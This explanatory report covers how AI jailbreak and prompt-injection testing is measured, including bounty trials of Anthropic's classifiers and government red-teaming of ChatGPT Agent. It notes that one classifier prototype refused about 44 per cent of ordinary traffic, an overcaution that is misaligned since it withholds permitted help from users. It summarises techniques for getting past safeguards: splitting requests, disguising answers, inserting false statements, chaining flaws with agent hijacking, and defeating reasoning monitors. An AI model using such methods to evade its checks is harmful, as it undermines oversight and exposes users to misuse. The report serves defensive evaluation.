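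Testers may also draw from the wrong pool of attacks. If a thousand attempts with one kind of attack all fail, that puts no limit on how often another kind would succeed. When Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But those messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the result does not prove that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

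Human attackers violate the independence assumption most, because they read each refusal, work out what caused it and try something else. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Kaur considers counting each message as a separate trial the most likely way for a developer to misuse the formula. If 20 testers send 3,000 such messages without success, the sample size is closer to 20, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15 per cent on the chance that the next tester of similar skill succeeds.

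Learning also changes the success rate. When government testers designed attacks for one particular model, the success rate rose from 11 to 81 per cent, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. A limit calculated from the older attacks would have held only for those attacks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures after launch by multiplying the measured rate by the number of queries, and calls this a first approximation that leaves out adaptive attackers.

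Even attackers who learn nothing can try again. A jailbreak that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). The chance per attempt and the chance per attacker therefore differ greatly, and readers need to know which one a company is reporting. Repeated attempts are also not fully independent. In CAISI's experiments, 25 tries at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance, success would have been almost certain, so presumably some of the tasks stayed difficult however often the testers tried.

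### Flaws as a stock

Rates suit misuse, where many people make similar requests. For product vulnerabilities it is often more natural to count flaws. Suppose a product has 20 before launch. Testers find 12, the developer fixes 10 of those, and 9 of the fixes hold, so 11 flaws remain. An attacker then finds each remaining flaw with probability 0.1, independently of the others. His chance of finding at least one is

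- without the testing: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent
- with the testing: 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69 per cent

The testing removed 45 per cent of the flaws but reduced the attacker's chance of getting in by only about a fifth, because one flaw is enough and 11 remain. If ten such attackers work separately, at least one is almost certain to find a flaw, with or without the testing. Even if the testers found all 20 flaws and the same share of repairs succeeded, 5 would remain and a single attacker's chance would be 41 per cent.

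The benefit looks larger if harm grows with every flaw the attacker finds. The attacker finds an average of 2 flaws without the testing and 1.1 with it, a reduction of 45 per cent. This average may be the better measure when each flaw exposes different data or different users.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made the pessimistic argument with larger numbers. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A government defender who tests for ten million hours finds 100,000, by his count, and still has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson overstated the defender's chance. On his assumptions, ten million hours of testing would uncover about 10,000 bugs, which gives a chance of 1 per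 cent.

Both examples assume that all flaws are equally hard to find, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. In a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson describes how testers find the most obvious bugs first. Attackers should tend to do the same. Suppose that 9 of the 20 flaws are easy to find and 11 are obscure, and that the attacker has a probability of 0.2 of finding each easy flaw and 0.02 of finding each obscure one. His chance of finding at least one flaw starts at 89 per cent, about the same as before. The nine lasting fixes reduce it to 20 per cent if they cover the easy flaws, but only to 87 per cent if they cover nine of the obscure ones.

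So nine repairs can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the testers search as attackers would. This is a good reason to use outsiders who know how criminals work. It also supports using a variety of testers, since Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after long testing by one person until a second tester quickly finds several bugs.

Anderson's model also helps in deciding how much access testers should have. He argues that in a large system the failure rate eventually falls only in inverse proportion to testing time, so halving it again takes as much testing as the company has already done. But if bugs are ten times easier to find with the source code, and only the testers have it, attackers face a failure rate ten times lower than the testers do. This advantage disappears if attackers can see the code too. For AI products, the model favours giving testers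 access that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models and classifier scores.

### Estimating what remains

In practice nobody knows the total number of flaws. One way to estimate it, which *Vulnerability Forecasting* calls the Lincoln index, is to have two teams search the same product without sharing results. If outsiders find 12 flaws, employees find 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the outsiders have found 60 per cent of the employees' flaws. If they also found 60 per cent of all flaws, the total is 12/0.6, or 20. However, both teams probably find the easy flaws, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. With 8 flaws in common, the estimate would be 15. The method also requires that the product not change during the search, and *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that developers who change code quickly may add flaws faster than they remove them.

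Reports from early users can also be used to estimate the chance that the next report will concern an unknown flaw. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) divides the number of flaws that only one user reported by the total number of reports. If 500 reports include 10 such flaws, the chance is about 2 per cent. This estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's own simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was below the true value in 47 per cent of runs. A more important limitation for security is that the method weights each flaw by how many users encounter it. *STADS* (2018) applies the same formula to automated testing, where the weights depend on the inputs that a machine happens to generate. An attacker may look for exactly those flaws that neither users nor machines encounter.

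### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson noted one exception to his argument. If half of a product's serious bugs have the same cause, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into working software) might remove them all at once, without anyone having to find them individually.

In the example with 20 flaws, suppose 15 depend on the assistant's ability to send e-mail without asking its user, and a tester finds one of those 15. If the developer fixes only that flaw, 19 remain and the attacker's chance falls from 88 to 86 per cent. If the developer instead makes the assistant ask before sending anything, 5 remain and the chance falls to 41 per cent. This single change, prompted by one report, reduces the risk more than the nine separate repairs, as long as users read what they are asked to approve.

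It is hard to know whether a fix covers a whole class of flaws. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Some of the defences consisted of training models on many known attacks in the hope that they would resist new ones. Removing an ability is more dependable than teaching a model to use it wisely, but it also makes the product less useful.

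### Raising the attacker's cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, argue that practical security aims to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. They would not say that testing fails because some flaws remain. They do not expect any model to become impossible to jailbreak, but they think repeated rounds of attack and repair can make jailbreaking much harder. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, similarly rejects the saying that attackers need one flaw while defenders must be perfect. Gaynor argues that the saying reduces a security team's job to finding and fixing bugs and implies that anything less than perfection is worthless.

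The stock model supports them. Suppose the developer removes none of the 20 flaws but uses monitoring and account bans to halve the attacker's chance of exploiting each one, from 0.1 to 0.05. The attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 88 to 64 per cent, slightly lower than if the developer had only removed nine flaws. Doing both reduces it to 43 per cent.

*TRACE* (2026) measures the attacker's cost as the average effort per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $200. If repairs reduce the success rate to one in ten thousand, a success costs $20,000. That would deter a fraudster who hoped to make $1,000, but not a government that valued the result at $1 million.

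There is evidence that defences can make jailbreaking substantially harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that jailbreaking most models still took little effort. UK AISI later compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours because they had to devise a new attack. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer. The systems had different defences, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from outside testing. Seven hours of expert work is also not a serious obstacle for a well-funded group.

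In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a hundredfold, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the estimate depends on the price of each query, how many of the candidate jailbreaks work and how much the working ones differ. Lower query prices would therefore make an attack cheaper even if the safeguards stayed the same. The $14,000 figure applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

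A higher cost deters fewer attackers when they can share it. If each attacker must find a new jailbreak, $14,000 will deter most of them, but if one person finds it and a thousand others copy it, the cost is about $14 each. Raising the cost therefore works best when the developer can detect a new jailbreak quickly and block it before it spreads. The developer can't block it in a model that people have downloaded, because it can't change their copies.

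Making one model harder to misuse also achieves little if attackers can turn to another, which is why FAR.AI describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model". UK AISI found that even on the same system, requests outside biology were often much easier to jailbreak. It still sees value in strong safeguards on the best models, because they give governments and defenders time to prepare before weaker or unprotected models catch up. The availability of other targets matters less for product vulnerabilities, because a thief who moves on to an easier target at least leaves this product's customers safer.

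Finally, the developer must correctly judge who the attackers are and what success is worth to them. Gaynor warns that an economic approach can make a company confident that it knows exactly how much security it needs when it has misjudged the attacker. For example, defences expensive enough to stop amateurs will not stop Russian military intelligence.

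## Experiments and contests that measure testers and safeguards

Researchers can measure how good testers are and how long a safeguard holds by letting people or programs attack a system under fixed rules and counting the successes. Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a scoring rule. Researchers disagree about when these rates can be used to compare systems.

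### What counts as a successful attack

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attacks measure different things, like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. In one of their examples, a new attack had a reported success rate of 89 per cent and an established one 31 per cent on the same model. The new attack was counted as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the established one had a single response per request. When they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 times each without any jailbreak, 83 per cent of the requests produced at least one response that counted as harmful. In an earlier study that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent.

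Some of the requests were also poor tests of safety. Ten of the 160 were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. A model that answers the other nine may be working as intended.

The judge, usually another AI model or a simple program, adds its own errors. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. They found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had written their own definition. They then ran eight common scoring tools on the same 1,040 responses from two Meta models. One model had answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two of the tools flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a joke.

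The success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the tool and the model. One tool gave 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, a gap that could be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A company could therefore conclude that either model was safer, depending on which tool it used. Wan labelled all the responses by hand and found almost no difference between the models.

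Large differences were more robust. When Wan and colleagues compared this attack with a much stronger one that disables a model's refusals, the stronger attack scored between 58 and 91 percentage points higher on all eight tools. It seems reasonable to trust a large gap if the same people measured both systems in the same way, and to ignore a gap of a few points between figures from different companies.

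### How instructions change the result

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the wording of testers' instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human testers and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories.

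The experiment used five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security firm Gray Swan and UK AISI had given human testers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

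The model that had rewritten the instructions then acted as the tester. It wrote 100 attacks from each version of the instructions and tried them on five models that anyone can download, making 22,500 attempts in total. About 7.5 per cent of the results were unusable, and a different AI model scored the remaining 20,812.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Target harm described broadly | 18.3% |
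| Target harm described in some detail | 16.1% |
| Target harm described in great detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

Worked examples were associated with the largest difference, but the evidence for this is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. Each of the five original texts either had examples or did not, and rewriting did not change that, so the comparison is between a few organisations' texts, which also differ in other ways. The same is true of definitions. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail.

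The averages also obscure how the effect of detail varied by type of harm. More detailed instructions reduced success for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, success with physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with the broadest instructions to 5.3 per cent with the most detailed. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger triggered the model's refusals.

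The kind of harm assigned to testers mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The instructions' length, detail, examples and definitions together explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in results. Adding the model, the kind of harm and the original text raised this to 10 per cent.

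The main limitation is that every attacker was an AI model. Such a model may become more cautious when given a definition of harm, whereas a human expert might ignore a poor brief or already know what the examples show. The main patterns held when a more advanced model generated the attacks, but they may not hold for people. Feffer and colleagues present the simulation as a reason to study human testers, not as a substitute for doing so.

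They also recommend that companies publish the instructions with the results. This advice applies whoever the attackers are, because without the instructions readers cannot tell which harms the testers were asked to look for.

### Automated attacks and human experts

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking AI systems, often by trying to extract hidden text. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Only 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49 per cent of the challenges they tried. When they used automation at any point, they solved 69.5 per cent, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked only by hand.

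The 22-percentage-point gap in success between automated and manual sessions is not a reliable estimate of how much automation helps a tester. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write a suitable program probably knew more and cared more about winning. The classification method also favoured persistent users, since someone who typed three messages and left would normally have counted as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used statistical and AI classifiers for the less obvious cases.

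An opposite bias would make automation look worse in the overall figures. Mulla and colleagues point out that few people bother to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automated attempts are concentrated on harder challenges. These data are not enough to tell which bias is larger. A proper test would randomly assign similar users to work with or without automation and give them the same challenges and the same amount of time.

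The automated sample is also smaller than it looks. Users automated only 347 of roughly 6,600 attempts at a whole challenge, and some challenges had a single automated success. The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right for all 868 such sessions, because the total would be almost twice the size of the data set.

Purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and mixed ones 63.1 per cent. Many users may have tried a second method only after the first had failed, so the gap does not show that human effort lowers the success rate. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated ones, but the easiest challenges probably account for much of the difference. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should devise the strategy and programs should try the variations, which is sensible but goes beyond what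 they measured.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, reach a similar view by comparing red teaming with social media moderation. They argue that automated moderation made mistakes where context mattered and left people to deal with them, so companies should use automation to extend experts' skills instead of replacing them. They support this by analogy and offer no measurements. Meanwhile, automated attacks have become stronger. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

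### Trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has paid outsiders several times to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model answers. The company trains these classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the first trial, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 by finding one method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

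An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half the average for a helpful-only model's answers. Anthropic estimated that participants spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours testing, and its usual figure of more than 3,000 hours is the lower end of that range. They submitted 113 reports, of which nine answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five.

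The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a novice needs reliable help with every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is only 0.6 per cent. This argument is convincing for a complete beginner who cannot work out the missing steps, but a partial jailbreak could be enough for a trained chemist who is missing one step.

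The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unfit to sell. Some participants learned to exploit the grading with very long answers that earned points for scattered facts but were not much use, so the best scores probably overstate how much dangerous help they obtained. One report that seemed to answer everything depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this error.

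Anthropic's best-known result, a fall in the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, comes from 10,000 computer-generated attacks about chemical weapons on a later version, not from these participants. That version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model without classifiers. Anthropic ran the same attacks with and without the classifiers, so the comparison isolates their effect. But the attacks were fixed, and a real attacker would adapt.

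Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison with a random tenth of the participants' queries. With only the model's own refusals as a safeguard, 14 per cent succeeded. Adding a classifier on the user's input reduced this to 2 per cent, and classifiers on both input and output reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the participants wrote these queries against a model protected by classifiers. Without the classifiers, they would have tried simpler methods and probably succeeded more than 14 per cent of the time.

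A public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

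Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate suspicious users and close gaps. Both points are fair, but a determined group would have had more than a week. The result also shows that a clean record can depend on when testing stops, since a demonstration that ended after five days would have reported no successes.

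### The January 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two ways around the original design. Attackers could split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by building a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. Anthropic then reduced the computation required by using a quick check to select which conversations need a closer look.

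Paid testers attacked four versions, trying to get answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
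| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version also refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and Anthropic says it needs about 1 per cent more computing. The gain in security therefore did not come from blocking more ordinary users, which would have been an easy way to achieve it.

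However, one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version had been exactly as weak as the previous generation, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries would have been 3.7, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. That calculation treats the queries as independent, which they were not. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. But the versions protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between trials.

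The time testers needed does not show the same steady improvement. The four attacks that answered every question on the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only such attack on the next version took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final version took 30. Because these are different kinds of attack and there are very few of them, the times are weak evidence of which version was strongest.

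The most informative result, reported in a footnote, is that no paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A company that had relied on the bounty alone would have thought this version safer than it was. The result is also the clearest sign in these trials that experts who use automation can find what a large crowd misses, although Cunningham and colleagues do not separate the experts' contribution from that of their tools. They thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions, but do not say who found these jailbreaks.

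### How long experts need

UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Both figures come from the first edition of the institute's trends report, which the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates to 18 December 2025. That edition covers models released up to October 2025, so the figures are evidence about an earlier generation of models.

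The time needed to break a system is easier to interpret than a success rate, because it is closer to the effort an attack takes. It also reflects what testers learn from each refusal. But the ratio of about 40 to 1 is based on one system at each date. If the first developer had blocked the publicly known method the day before the test, the same system might have lasted for hours. The experts presumably also became more skilled in the six months between the tests, which would make the real improvement larger than it looks.

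The times vary as much between subjects as between systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's staff, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and where they direct it. A long time for biological misuse is therefore no reason to expect strong protection against fraud or hacking.

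A short time does not prove that the danger is great, either. UK AISI measures whether a model complies with forbidden requests, and notes that this does not show whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them.

### Public contests against AI agents

The classifier trials and UK AISI's times concern misuse, but the largest recent contest concerns attacks on a product's users. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run an online arena since September 2024 where people compete for prizes by getting AI systems to break their rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened the arena on 20 October 2026 with a prompt injection contest, in which contestants plant instructions in web pages or forum posts that an AI agent will come across. Anthropic,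 Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

Kahn's article appeared on the day the contest opened, so it could not include results. For the first contest, Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, described how long it took to break the models but gave no success rates. He said some open Chinese models failed within minutes, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's took many hours but usually failed within about a day. He says the companies have since made their models considerably more robust.

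The contestants have changed as well. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although the arena's online community still has about 15,000 members. Fewer successful attacks could therefore mean that the models are stronger, that fewer skilled people are attacking them, or both. To find out which, an organiser could include the same older model in every contest and check whether people still break it as quickly.

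Contests also produce attacks that others can reuse. UK AISI took attacks from an earlier public contest it had organised with Gray Swan and ran them against models of differing ability. The models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted the attacks. A company therefore cannot expect a more capable model to be safer without further work on its defences.

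The sponsors' gain in security is harder to determine. They can use the winning attacks to train their models or check later versions. A prize fund suggests that they want the attacks, but it does not show that they fixed the flaws. The scenarios are also simulations, so a company still has to check whether a winning attack would work on its actual product. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with models that lack safeguards. Participants in these contests sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public is less likely to learn what they found.

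### Products with and without outside advice

None of these studies compares products that had outside advice before release with similar products that did not. Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions, Mulla and colleagues compared methods of attack, and Anthropic compared versions of a safeguard. The work on the classifiers comes closest to such a comparison, because testing exposed weaknesses, Anthropic redesigned the system, and testers then found fewer serious flaws per query. But Anthropic's own staff also tested the classifiers, and there was no version tested only by staff to compare against.

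A direct trial would randomly assign some of a group of similar products to outside testing and count the serious flaws found in each product in the year after release. If half the products would have such a flaw without outside testing and 30 per cent with it, the company would need about 93 products in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's internal red team had examined more than 100 products by October 2024, so a very large software company might just be able to run such a trial. A developer that releases a few major models a year could not, but it could run smaller trials on individual features.

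## Case reports of flaws found and fixed

Without a trial like that, the most detailed evidence that outside testing changes a product comes from case reports. A useful report explains what access the testers had, what they found, what the developer changed and whether anyone checked the change, but few published reports cover all four.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can browse websites where its user is logged in, so an attacker who hijacks it can do real damage. Before the launch on 17 July 2025, several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff attacked it with prompt injections. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) withholds the details to avoid guiding attackers, but it reports some results for the model without its other defences. The model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95 per cent of test scenarios based on red teaming. It resisted only 67 per cent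 of attempts to make it fetch private data and pass the data on, compared with 75 per cent for the best version of an earlier agent, Operator. OpenAI added filters, limits on network access and requests for the user's confirmation, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI had received early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, but the team attacked the version that the public was already using.

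CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then got past those protections by combining the two flaws, both conventional, with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, which would be enough for a criminal who could try it on many users. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

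The case is a good argument for mixed teams. A conventional software specialist might have dismissed the two flaws as unexploitable, as CAISI first did, and someone who knew only prompt injection might never have found them. CAISI's team had both skills and also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

This case is not a clear success for testing before release, though. The flaws remained after work by several outside organisations and OpenAI's staff, and users were exposed to them from launch until the repair. OpenAI does not say how long that was, whether anyone else had found the flaws, or whether CAISI tested the fix. Early access probably made the later attack easier to develop. If CAISI had also attacked the early version, it might have found the flaws before anyone was at risk.

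### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI concerned misuse, and much of it took place before launch. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

Its access went beyond the helpful-only models and prototypes described earlier. Testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so they could examine others separately. OpenAI also turned off account bans and built special test configurations in response to the testers' findings. The two teams met about once a week.

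UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. Some of the most useful findings were configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better classifier might not have helped with these. UK AISI found them because it tested the whole product as well as the model.

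Four rounds of attack and repair before the launch of ChatGPT Agent uncovered seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. UK AISI had run its first tests on an older model, o3, with older safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven jailbreaks, but on launch day it was still planning to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, so apparently no outsider had checked the final patches before the product's release. Even after these repairs, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's defences.

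According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI also had some evidence for its argument that an ordinary user developing such an attack would lose the account. It sent two days of red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every tester active on those days went into the queue for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This shows that the process catches people who attack openly and often, but an attacker who worked slowly from several accounts would be harder to catch.

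### Other testers of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They submitted 110 results they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the product had been too cautious about harmless biology. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company either patched these before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it does not say how many it patched.

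At least 94 of the 110 submissions that the experts considered unsafe were therefore below the company's threshold. The experts may have been too strict or the threshold too high, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the conversations. The number of flaws "found and fixed" depends heavily on who decides what counts as a flaw.

FAR.AI, the research organisation that later estimated the cost of jailbreaks, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some but not all of the defences. It considered the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. But it warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

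| Testers | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | Pre-release web interface with early safeguards | Hours not given | 16 submissions above the risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | Not described | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | Monitors' reasoning and internal policy text, among other things | Four rounds | 7 universal jailbreaks |

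These results describe a system that OpenAI then changed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that because OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, nobody knows how hard it is to find new ones. The objection is sound, and to answer it OpenAI would have had to give the repaired system to a new team and report how long that team took to find new vulnerabilities. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praises the detailed system card and the extensive outside testing, but leaves open whether the safeguards will prevent misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It was relying on such jailbreaks being hard to find, on the threat of a ban and on responding quickly.

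### A safeguard that Anthropic redesigned

CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including before the releases of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it step by step to stronger defences. It also gave them documents on the safeguards' design and known vulnerabilities.

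The testers found that adding certain false statements to a conversation could get it past the early classifiers entirely. They also disguised harmful requests or broke them into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests.

The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the standard detection methods missed them. Anthropic concluded that the safeguard's design was at fault, so it restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that jailbreak. In the earlier example of a product with 20 flaws, a change of this kind reduced the risk more than nine separate repairs did.

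Anthropic did not describe the new structure. It may be related to the classifier that reads a question and its answer together, which Cunningham and colleagues presented in January 2026 as a response to similar attacks. If so, the lower rate of serious vulnerabilities in their later trials with paid attackers is some evidence that the redesign worked. The redesigned classifiers were still breakable, and by September 2025 the government testers had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

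Anthropic's account is less specific than OpenAI's, omitting the number of flaws, dates and success rates. Anthropic reports that testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment but doesn't identify which were found when, so readers cannot tell how many it fixed before the public could exploit them.

Outside testing also led to a classifier for nuclear questions, which Anthropic built with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency. The agency's staff had red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year before they and Anthropic began work on a safeguard. Anthropic reports that, in tests on artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, with an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

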